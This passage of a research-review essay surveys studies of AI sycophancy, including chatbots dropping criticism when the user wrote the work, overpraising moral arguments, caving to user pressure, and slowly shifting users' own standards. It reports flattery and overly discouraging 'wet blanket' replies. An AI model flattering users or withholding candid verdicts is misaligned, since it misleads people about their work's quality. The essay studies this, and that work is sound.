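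Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tried to separate the verdict from the tone. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and wondered whether they had behaved badly. Each model first evaluated the narrator as a third person, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. The models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts when replying to the user. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, with Llama turning 4.0% of its favourable verdicts into critical ones and Claude none.

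Part of this difference may exist because the first version asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model could leave out a verdict that nobody had requested. The posts also concerned people's conduct, which is a more delicate subject than a budget. Still, the result suggests that the analyst should not be reassured when a chatbot does not say whether the proposal is good enough, because it might have been much franker about the same proposal from a stranger.

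Information about the user can also make a chatbot less candid. For most of the models Li and colleagues tested, information about the user's emotional state widened the gap, and loneliness and distress widened it most. The models often avoided giving a verdict. An analyst who mentions having had a dreadful week may get sympathy instead of the warning she needs.

Many chatbots also store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile directly before messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model. When the profile matched the person in the message, such agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, while someone else's profile had little effect. With a matching profile, the rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so the choice of chatbot matters a good deal.

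The models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little willingness to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages that signalled great willingness. They therefore seem to give less criticism to people who want it less. Human judges may well do the same, but the study did not include a human comparison.

### When is praise excessive?

These tests mostly measure agreement and missing criticism, but a chatbot can also point out every fault in a proposal and still call it brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise directly, defining it as praise beyond what the quality of the work and the person's expected ability warrant. By this definition, it is flattery to congratulate an engineer on a simple sum, though the same praise would be fine for a five-year-old.

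They first measure the praise in a reply. An AI model labels each sentence that contains praise by its target, which can be the person ("you're brilliant"), the process ("you thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("that's a strong argument"). It also rates the strength of the praise from 0 to 1. The ratings for each target add up to the observed praise, P. The next step is to calculate the warranted praise, W, and the excess, X:

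W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

X = P − W, or 0 if W is larger than P

V is the quality of the work and E is the quality we expect from this person, both from 0 to 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises when people exceed expectations, but only up to a limit. The parameters α, β₀ and β₁ set how generous the standard is. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three targets.

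Suppose α = 2, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 4, which are invented parameters. The analyst's draft has a quality of 0.6, and the expected quality for someone with her experience is 0.7. The warranted praise is 2 × σ(−1.4), or about 0.4. A chatbot calls the proposal "strong" (0.5) and its argument "exceptionally compelling" (0.9), for a total of 1.4 and an excess of 1.0. If a newcomer with an expected quality of 0.2 had written the same draft, the warranted praise would be 2 × σ(0.6), or about 1.3, and the excess would be only 0.1.

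Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the formula's real parameters to their own judgments of responses from two models, then tested it on responses they had held back. In 92% of comparisons, the formula ranked a response whose praise they had called excessive above one whose praise they had not. GPT-5.4 did so in only 70% when asked to judge the praise directly, so asking a chatbot whether it has just flattered someone is not a reliable check.

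The formula also did fairly well (84%) against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other, and less with the researchers, which suggests that what counts as too much praise is partly a matter of taste.

The researchers then applied the formula to four models. The models replied to invented users of varying ability, who offered moral arguments, profound-sounding statements, and answers to school mathematics, chemistry and economics problems. Half the users' messages ended with "What do you think?" The table shows the share of replies with excessive praise.

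| Model | All replies | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The overall figure for GPT-5.4 looks like a mistake. For the other three models, the overall figure is the average of the two conditions, and that average would be about 11% for GPT-5.4. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking GPT-5.4 against Claude, although both clearly flattered less than the other two models.

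Every model flattered users more when they asked for its opinion, as people do when they seek feedback. The wording of the request may also matter. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that models are more sycophantic when a request reads like conversation than when it reads like an evaluation task, and "What do you think?" reads like conversation.

The subject made an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of replies about chemistry. The formula may exaggerate this gap, since the rates were 29.6% and 5.7% under the researchers' own labels for a sample of the model's replies. For GPT-5.4, the rates under their labels were 49.6% for moral reasoning and 1.0% for chemistry.

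A chemistry answer can be checked, and it often needs no more praise than "that's correct." Moral arguments can't be checked this way, and the models tended to describe ordinary ones as unusually perceptive. When a therapist offered a shallow argument, Claude said that "most people would not arrive at" it naturally. It even found something interesting in the statement "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." A project proposal contains both kinds of material, so the analyst can expect a fairly sober response if she asks whether her costs add up, and a much more flattering one if she asks whether her case for the project is convincing.

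The models' praise also varied too little to be informative. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the replies into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12, but actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Weak contributions got too much praise and the best ones too little, so an analyst with an outstanding proposal might not learn how good it is.

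Most of the excess praise was about the work, not the person. This is mildly good news if Kluger and DeNisi are right that feedback does the most harm when it draws people's attention to themselves. But overpraising the work can still mislead someone about whether to submit it.

The formula doesn't measure that danger very well, because it adjusts for inexperience. By that formula, the newcomer in the example received almost no excess praise, yet "exceptionally compelling" gives him the same wrong idea of his chances as it gives the analyst. The committee won't fund a mediocre proposal just because its author is new.

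### Does a candid assistant produce better work?

If flattery hides faults, people with a candid assistant should write better final drafts. Naveed and Fain tested this with 198 people in the United States, who each wrote two complaint emails, one to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of comments from GPT-5.4-mini, and revised it themselves. The researchers randomly assigned them to a candid, mildly flattering, strongly flattering or standard version of the model.

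Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded every draft from 0 to 5 without knowing which assistant the writer had used or whether it was the first or last draft. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the candid assistant, 0.29 with the standard model, 0.32 with the mild flatterer and 0.24 with the strong one. Final scores, adjusted for first-draft quality, did not differ detectably between assistants.

Candour may still be useful despite this result. The margins of error allow for differences of up to about 0.2 points from the standard model, which is large compared with the average improvement of 0.3 points. The emails were easy, and most of the writers rated their English as advanced. The researchers had also told all four assistants that they could point out problems with clarity, grammar and missing content, so even the flattering ones could give useful comments. Everyone received comments, so some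 of the improvement may have come simply from rereading the email.

Another weak point is that the grader was an AI, which may miss differences that the property manager would notice, and no human grades were available to check it. People with the candid assistant added 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mild flatterer. They seem to have taken the comments seriously, but this did not detectably raise their grades.

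Flattery may matter less when a chatbot suggests edits than when it judges quality. It can call an email excellent and still point out a missing detail, such as when a pair of headphones arrived. Naveed and Fain measured whether writers' emails improved, but not whether the writers knew how good their emails were.

### What people prefer

In a separate study, the same researchers found that people liked the candid assistant less. The email writers didn't rate their assistants. The ratings came from 200 other people, who discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the same four assistants.

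On a five-point scale, people rated the candid assistant 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. They were less satisfied with it than with any of the others, and trusted it less than the standard model (3.73 against 4.26). It had instructions to challenge mistakes and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its brusque manner more than its honesty, and might rate a tactful critic higher.

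The two flattering assistants got no better ratings than the standard model, which was already quite accommodating. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to factual questions, the standard model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the candid version and 8.7% for the strong flatterer. A chatbot that withdraws a criticism when the analyst objects may just be giving in to pressure.

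Cheng and colleagues found a clearer preference for flattery. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants either read an AI's response to an imaginary dispute or discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got the flattering version rated the response's quality 9% higher, trusted the AI 6% to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right.

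In the live experiment, however, the researchers had instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, rather than to judge it impartially. Some of the preference for the flattering chatbot may therefore be a dislike of being condemned. Work also differs from a quarrel with a friend, where there may never be a ruling on who was right. The committee will eventually tell the analyst what it thinks of her proposal, so she may discover that the chatbot flattered her, but only after she has submitted it.

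People also had trouble recognising the flattery, which is more worrying. Participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. The cost-value account predicts that people return to judges they find useful and credible. If flattery makes a judge seem more credible, frequent use of that judge is poor evidence that its judgments are good. The next section covers whether such judgments gradually change what people consider good work.

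### Mistakes that have nothing to do with flattery

Candid feedback can still be inaccurate. One way to check an AI's accuracy is to compare its judgments with those of experts, and on well-defined tasks the two can agree very closely. In *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT mark answers to business cases about choosing a market for a new product. Participants had to find and explain errors planted in each case, such as confusing a type of customer with a feature of the product. Under some conditions, ChatGPT's marks agreed completely with human marks. Participants also found its feedback as convincing and useful as feedback from instructors.

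In this study, the examiners knew the errors before marking began. Takahashi and colleagues note that earlier studies found AI less accurate when answers were ambiguous or depended on context. Nobody has planted errors in the analyst's proposal, and some of its weaknesses may matter only to this committee.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) compared AI comments on research papers with those of human reviewers at scientific journals and a machine-learning conference. The two overlapped significantly, especially on major points, although the AI emphasised some aspects more than the reviewers did. The overlap suggests that the AI found problems that experts also cared about, but it doesn't show whether the AI's other comments were original insights or mistakes.

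Such comparisons may also overstate how accurately a chatbot will judge the analyst's work, because the AI in these studies assessed work that the person asking hadn't written. The authorship test and the Reddit experiment both suggest that models give more lenient assessments when the person asking is the author. An AI that marks an answer as an expert would when an examiner submits it might be more lenient when the candidate submits the same answer.

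AI judges' verdicts also depend on who they are told wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which AI judges most favoured texts labelled as an expert's, then an ordinary human's, then an AI's. In a study by Saraf and colleagues, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. The analyst might therefore get a better verdict on the same draft by attributing it to a senior colleague.

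It is harder to tell whether AI judges favour AI-written text when nobody labels it, because a model may give high marks to text that resembles its own either from a bias towards that style or because the text is better. If the analyst lets a chatbot rewrite her summary and then asks the same chatbot which version is stronger, its choice of the rewrite is weak evidence that the committee will agree.

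Length can also mislead an AI judge, because a longer text may look more thorough without being better. Naveed and Fain told their grader not to reward length alone. If the grader had done so anyway, the candid group's longer emails would have had an advantage, so this bias can't explain why candour didn't raise the scores.

A chatbot may also guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. Models have improved at this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced false information in 4.2% of cases in the company's tests, down from 12.2% (The Next Web, 2026). But a chatbot can get every fact right and still be guessing about the committee.

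Newer models may also flatter less than the ones in these studies. Even the papers published in October and November 2026 tested earlier models, and comparable figures for the GPT-6 generation don't seem to exist yet. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, and Claude Sonnet 5. The same assessment found a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, the company's term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The analyst therefore can't assume that a gloomy verdict on her proposal is more accurate than praise would have been.

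## Can an AI judge shift a person's standards?

If the analyst knows that her chatbot flatters people, she can discount its praise of one proposal. But if she shows it every draft for a year, her own standards may gradually loosen to match its praise, which is harder to discount. She would then overrate her work even without asking the chatbot.

She might settle for a proposal she considers a 7 out of 10, when she used to hold out for an 8. Or she might keep aiming for an 8 but start giving 8s to work she would once have marked 7. The second change is harder to notice because she still believes her proposals are 8s.

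### How people take on a standard

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, the social psychologist Kelman (1958) distinguished three reasons why people accept influence from others. People comply to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a penalty. For example, an analyst adds three years of costs to a project proposal because her manager decides her bonus. People identify with someone when they value the relationship, so the analyst adds the costs because she admires her manager and wants to work as he does. People internalize a behaviour when it fits their own values. In this case, she adds the costs because she has come to think that nobody should fund a project without knowing what it will cost in its third year.

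Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes what gives a judge each kind of influence, and when its effects appear.

| Process | What gives the judge influence | When the new behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over things the person needs | When the judge can see it |
| Identification | A relationship the person wants to have | When she has that relationship in mind |
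| Internalization | Expertise and trustworthiness | Whenever the values behind it are relevant |

Kelman tested this on Black first-year college students, who each heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these, depending on the interview. The students then filled in three questionnaires. Those who had heard the powerful speaker expressed changed attitudes only when he would see their answers, and those who had heard the attractive speaker only when something reminded them of him. Those who had heard the credible speaker expressed changed attitudes whether or not he would see their answers or they were reminded of him.

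A private chatbot has no control over the analyst's bonus, and few people want to be like one, so its influence on her standards depends mostly on whether she finds it credible. If she does, that influence should persist even when she isn't using it, so the chatbot could still be harmful despite having no power over her.

An earlier experiment by Kelman suggests that pressure to agree can make people's private opinions change less. Seventh-grade students heard an argument about comic books that they disagreed with and then wrote essays on the subject. Those who were strongly encouraged to support the argument, with a guaranteed reward, agreed with it most in their essays, but students who had more freedom changed their private opinions more.

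Praise may also be easier to internalize than criticism. Kelman's definition of internalization includes accepting a view because it fits one's picture of oneself. An analyst who already thinks she writes well can accept a chatbot's praise without changing her mind. But Kelman developed his model to explain how single persuasive messages change people's attitudes, and it may be less accurate for hundreds of short exchanges about drafts.

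According to Bandura's *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (1991), people learn their standards from how important people in their lives react to what they do, from direct teaching, and from watching how others judge their own work. A chatbot can do something like all three in one evening when it reacts to the analyst's summary, explains what a good summary contains, and writes one that it describes as an improvement.

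Bandura also argues that people construct their own standards from several sources, which often conflict, rather than passively absorbing the standards around them. The analyst has her manager's comments, the committee's past decisions and her own earlier proposals, which she probably wants to improve on. A newcomer has fewer sources, so a chatbot should influence him more. It should also have more influence in offices where people get feedback from it much more often than from their manager.

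The kind of work matters too. Bandura points out that people can easily tell whether they have balanced a chequebook, but that most activities have no absolute measure of success. The analyst can check whether her costs add up without anyone's standard, but she needs one to decide whether her case for the project is convincing. AI models overpraise most on questions like the second.

### What people do about a gap

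In control theory, a person can respond to a gap between feedback and their standard by improving the work, changing the standard, rejecting the feedback or giving up. If the chatbot marks the proposal 6 and the analyst wants an 8, she can work harder on it, settle for a 6 because the grant is small, dismiss the mark because the chatbot has no information about the committee, or decide not to apply this year.

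An employee can reject a private chatbot's criticism without explaining herself, so she will probably reject it more often than she rejects her manager's, and less often respond by working harder or lowering her aim. None of the studies described so far compared all four responses to the same criticism from a person and from a machine.

Praise creates no such gap. If the chatbot gives the proposal 8.5, the analyst has reached her aim and can stop. Or she may raise her aim, since people who reach a level often look for a harder one, according to Bandura. In an experiment he describes, people who learned how they were doing but set themselves no goal did not increase their effort. Those who aimed to beat their previous performance increased their effort most. Exaggerated praise could therefore make an ambitious analyst more ambitious, but it might do so by persuading her to apply for a grant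 she has no chance of winning.

The four responses all assume that the analyst measures the gap correctly. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep a room at 18 if its thermometer reads two degrees too high. A generous judge could affect her in the same way, by changing how she measures her work without changing the standard she aims for.

### An invented example of drift

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. At first, the analyst marks her own work accurately on a ten-point scale. Her chatbot always marks it 1.5 points too high, and after each round her marking moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's.

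After the first round she overrates her work by 0.15 points. The chatbot is now only 1.35 points more generous than she is, so the second round adds 0.135, for a total of 0.285. After n rounds she overrates it by

dₙ = 1.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After ten rounds this comes to about 0.98 points. If she still aims for an 8, she will now stop when the proposal is really a 7.

The drift slows as she approaches the chatbot's scale and can't exceed 1.5 points. Regular feedback from a stricter source lowers this limit. Suppose her manager, whose marks are accurate, comments instead of the chatbot in every fifth round. The table shows how much she overrates her work if his comments move her a tenth of the way towards his scale, and how much if they move her three tenths because she trusts him more.

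| Rounds so far | Chatbot only | Manager every fifth round, moves her a tenth | Manager every fifth round, moves her three tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Eventually | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.67 |

The figures with the manager apply just after he has commented. Her error then grows again until his next turn, eventually reaching 1.26 or 0.95 points. A single honest review would only delay the drift, because the chatbot would keep pulling her towards the same ceiling. The manager's comments also help only if he is stricter than the chatbot, and many managers are lenient.

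The example assumes that the chatbot is generous by a fixed amount, but a sycophantic chatbot partly follows the user's own opinion. If it repeats the mark she gives herself, her scale doesn't move. If it always adds 1.5 points to her own mark, her scale rises by 0.15 points every round. She would overrate her work by 1.5 points after ten rounds and 3 after twenty, and the error would keep growing until she gave herself the top mark.

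A chatbot that only repeats a person's opinion can still do harm. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models someone who tells a chatbot what she believes, receives examples chosen to fit that belief, and treats them as independent evidence. On average, the exchange makes her surer of her belief but no more likely to be right. An analyst who already overrates her budget would go on overrating it by the same amount and would be harder to talk out of it.

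Knowing that a chatbot flatters may not fully protect the analyst. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even though they recognised it as insincere.

Short conversations seem to affect confidence more than opinions. When Naveed and Fain had people discuss policy questions with assistants given different instructions, which assistant people talked to had no detectable effect on how often they changed their minds. But people were more likely to become less confident after talking to the candid assistant than after talking to the standard model. Each discussion lasted at most seven turns, so this is weak evidence about the effect of having an AI judge one's drafts for a year.

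### People do absorb an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence for drift. In one experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but the first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on these slightly biased answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

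Another 50 people did the task alone and then with this AI. In the second stage, they gave their own answer to each set of faces, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer to the same faces, rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. That is about three quarters of the way from their rate alone to the AI's.

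People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but the label also mattered. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the same human answers came from an AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose to 54.6%. But at the financial services company, the AI label made people trust feedback less. Perhaps people assume that a computer is good at averaging faces but not at judging an employee. The analyst may likewise take a chatbot's opinion of her grammar more seriously than its opinion of her project.

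In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. A biased algorithm gave estimates that were about 25 points too high. The estimates of the 50 people who worked only with this algorithm became about 5 points too high on average, and the error grew over time. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it.

People also didn't realise how much the biased algorithm affected them. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equally large effects. So if the analyst says her chatbot hasn't changed her standards, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

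An AI may be able to shift a person's standards without giving verdicts. Glickman and Sharot showed people sets of AI-generated pictures of financial managers for 1.5 seconds each, and 85% of the pictures were of white men. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. This suggests that the analyst could also learn a standard from examples, just by reading the proposals a chatbot writes for her.

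Fitting the formula from the invented example to these results suggests that people moved roughly 0.3% of the remaining distance per trial with the dots and 0.5% with the faces, rather than the example's 10%. At those rates, the analyst would need between 210 and 350 rounds, instead of ten, to overrate her work by 0.98 points. If she showed the chatbot one draft every working day, that would take about a year or more.

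Her own rate could be much faster or slower. A chatbot gives reasons as well as marks, and reasons are more persuasive than a number on a screen. But she knows more about proposals than anyone knows about a crowd of faces seen for half a second. The people in these experiments had no other source of feedback and nothing to lose by being wrong. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted after people stopped working with the AI, so we can't tell whether the participants had internalized it or would soon have returned to normal.

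### Guessing what the judge wants

People can also adapt to an AI before it gives them any feedback. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports how people behave when they know an AI will assess them, based on twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, 2025). People tried to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they believed AI valued analysis most (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). Job candidates also played down their empathy and creativity (Harvard Business Review, *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, 2025).

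An AI judge may change which qualities people try to show in their work, rather than how much quality they expect. If an analyst assumes that chatbots rate work with more figures more highly, she may add another table and cut the paragraph about why the project matters. Her standard would then shift towards what she thinks chatbots rate highly, and she may be wrong.

Candidates who play down their intuition for an AI assessor are probably complying, in Kelman's terms, because they want the job and the assessor decides who gets it. The results don't show that the candidates themselves valued intuition any less, or that they would play it down with a human interviewer the next day, and Kelman's model predicts that they wouldn't.

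The model also predicts a weaker effect with a private chatbot, because the analyst gains nothing by impressing it. If the funding committee starts using AI to screen proposals, she will have good reason to write for the AI. After several years of winning grants that way, she might come to believe that this is how proposals should be written, and her compliance would have become internalization. This is speculative, but many people come to share their employer's preferences about writing in the same way.

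### Evidence over months

No study seems to have measured whether workers' standards drift over months of AI feedback. The closest studies followed students for a term and measured related outcomes.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 first-year humanities students at an Estonian university. For each of 13 assignments, the students wrote a short reflective essay, asked a chatbot for feedback using a prompt from the course, and added a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 2,988 of these comments.

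The share of comments that mainly said the feedback gave usable suggestions fell from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last. More students complained that the advice was generic or that the AI had misread their essay, and some objected to overly soft praise. In control theory's terms, students were increasingly rejecting the feedback. If people trust a chatbot less as they get to know it, the analyst would move a smaller fraction of the way towards the chatbot's scale each time, and drift would slow sooner than in the invented example.

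But students who complain about a chatbot's praise may still have come to believe some of it, and the study didn't measure how they judged their own essays. They may also have complained because they were tired of the course. An AI-text detector classified 8.5% of essays as likely AI-generated on the first assignment and 40.3% on the last, so many of the later comments were probably about feedback on essays the students hadn't written.

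*Beyond Access* (2026) compared undergraduates' self-assessments with how well they performed without help. The students had studied statistics without a language model, with unrestricted use of one, or with guided use. At the end, the group without a model overrated itself by 7.7 points and the guided group by 4.0, while the unrestricted group underrated itself by 8.3.

The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was borderline, and there was no detectable difference after two earlier topics. Still, if using AI generally inflated people's opinion of themselves, we would expect the opposite result. Bandura argues that people take less credit for work when they think they had a lot of help, which may explain the finding. But the model mainly helped these students learn, while the analyst asks her chatbot to judge her work.

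Measuring drift requires having people rate the same thing more than once. If the analyst marks this year's proposals higher than last year's, the proposals may simply be better. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated the same control idea in two waves, alongside AI-generated research ideas. The change in the control idea's rating showed how far the scientists' standards had moved, so the researchers could subtract that change before deciding whether the AI's newer ideas were better.

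An employer could do the same with a dozen old proposals. Staff would mark them every month without help. During those months, they would also use chatbots that the researchers had randomly set to be generous, accurate or strict. They would mark the proposals once more some weeks after losing access to the chatbots. If marks from the group with generous chatbots had risen and stayed up, that would be good evidence of internalization.

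### Can standards rise instead?

An AI judge could also raise the analyst's standards if it is stricter than a lenient manager, or better informed than one who has never written a successful proposal.

In the invented example, an accurate chatbot could also reduce the analyst's error. Suppose years of kind comments from her manager have taught her to overrate her work by one point, and she starts using a chatbot that marks accurately. If she moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards its scale each round, she will overrate her work by only 0.35 points after ten rounds.

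Glickman and Sharot found this kind of improvement in people who worked with an accurate algorithm. In the longer version of the experiment, the average error in participants' own estimates of the moving dots fell by about 3.6 percentage points. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it here either. An accurate judge is valuable because people learn from it, which is also why a biased one is dangerous.

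People's expectations can rise without any feedback on their own work. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Voters can choose the better answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed.

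For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of the rise. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Question difficulty, as far as the researchers could measure it, didn't account for the change.

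Chen and colleagues think voters had got used to better AI and expected more of every model. They can't tell whether people demanded higher quality or had become better at spotting flaws. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, people's choices of the better answer showed no similar trend. Someone who worries that her standards are drifting may therefore do better to compare a new draft with an old one than to give the new one a mark.

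These voters were judging AI answers, not their own work. But if people get used to better writing from AI, they may also expect more from themselves. The analyst has read hundreds of fluent summaries, and one that satisfied her three years ago may now look clumsy. That would be a real rise in her standards, at least for summaries.

A stricter judge isn't necessarily a better one. If the chatbot marks every proposal two points too low, the analyst may waste a week on a draft that was ready to send, or never send it. Bandura cites evidence that people who attend only to their failures improve little or get worse.

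An AI can also be strict about the wrong things. A chatbot may be a better guide than her manager to how proposals usually read, and its feedback may teach her never to submit an unclear summary. But her manager knows that this committee turns down projects without three years of costs. Using feedback from both may give her higher standards than either could have taught her, but if she relies only on the chatbot, she may become much more demanding about her prose and still submit a proposal with only one year of costs.

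## Does work become more alike when many people consult the same judge?

If the analyst learns from a chatbot to care more about her prose than her costs, only her own proposals suffer. But the committee may receive forty proposals with the same strengths and gaps if every applicant uses the same chatbot.

Homogenization can affect the wording and form of work, its ideas, or the values people use to judge it. Wording and form converge when every proposal opens with the same kind of summary, and ideas converge when more applicants propose the same project. Values converge when applicants come to agree about what makes a proposal good, for example that a balanced proposal is better than a bold one.

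Work can become alike in format without becoming alike in content or in the values behind it. Forty proposals with identical headings can still describe forty different projects, and a committee may find them easier to compare. Shared values are harder to notice and probably matter more, because people use them to decide which ideas to drop before anyone else sees them.

### Many managers or one model

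Managers disagree about what good work is. One wants detailed costs, and another prefers ambition. If analysts in different offices partly adopt their managers' standards, they keep some of that disagreement, which they can't do in the same way if they all consult one chatbot.

An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose we can put each person's standard on a numerical scale, such as how much detail they think a budget needs. Variance measures how spread out the numbers are (it is the average squared distance from their mean). Say it is 4 among people before they consult anyone, and also 4 among judges, whose standards are unrelated to those of the people they advise. Afterwards, each person's standard is

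½ × their own standard + ½ × their judge's standard

Halving a set of numbers divides its variance by four, so people's own standards contribute 1 to the variance. If everyone has a different judge, the judges' standards contribute another 1, for a total of 2. If everyone has the same judge, the judge's standard adds the same amount to each person's sum. This doesn't change the differences between people, so the variance is 1.

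The judge's quality doesn't affect this result. A brilliant chatbot might raise everyone's standard, but the variance would still be 1.

Real workplaces fall between these cases, because colleagues often share a manager and people use different chatbots. If the standards of any two people's judges correlate at r, the variance is 2 − r.

| Who judges | Variance of people's standards afterwards |
|---|---|
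| Nobody | 4 |
| A different, unrelated judge for each person | 2 |
| Different chatbots whose standards correlate at .8 | 1.2 |
| The same judge for everyone | 1 |

People who consult different managers also become more alike, because taking advice tends to move people toward the average. Chatbot users should therefore be compared with those who consult different managers, not with those who never ask anyone.

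### When AI supplies the words or ideas

Most research on homogenization studies AI that gives people suggestions, ideas or text to continue from, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out. In the best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five.

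Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas. Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and whether it might become a publishable book. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most.

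But the stories also became more alike, so readers had a narrower choice even though each writer was better off with the AI. Doshi and Hauser used a language model to measure how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of people working alone covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases equal about 11% and 9% of that range.

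The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found that people working with AI were more creative, by 0.27 standard deviations, but that their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. The diversity estimate comes from only six comparisons involving about 1,000 participants, and its confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

Writing can also converge toward one culture's style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and wrote an e-mail asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For about half of them, GPT-4o suggested the next few words as they typed.

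With the AI's suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from .48 to .54, where 1 means identical. Indians moved towards Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards Indians', although both shifts were small. The first food the AI suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians writing about Diwali often described religious rituals when they worked without AI, but tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings when they used it.

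The e-mails are closest to office work. A simple program correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American for 82.9% of the e-mails written without suggestions, but only 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time, so the suggestions had removed most of the differences the program relied on. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested similarity by treating thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts. This makes the rise in similarity look more certain than it is.

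An AI that only judges essays can't add content to them, such as a mention of sushi. It can still influence which ideas people keep, but the size of the effect in these experiments doesn't show how strongly. In practice, chatbots often rewrite work as well as judge it. The analyst may ask only for an opinion and also get a rewritten summary. If she pastes that in, these experiments apply to her directly.

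### When AI mostly comments

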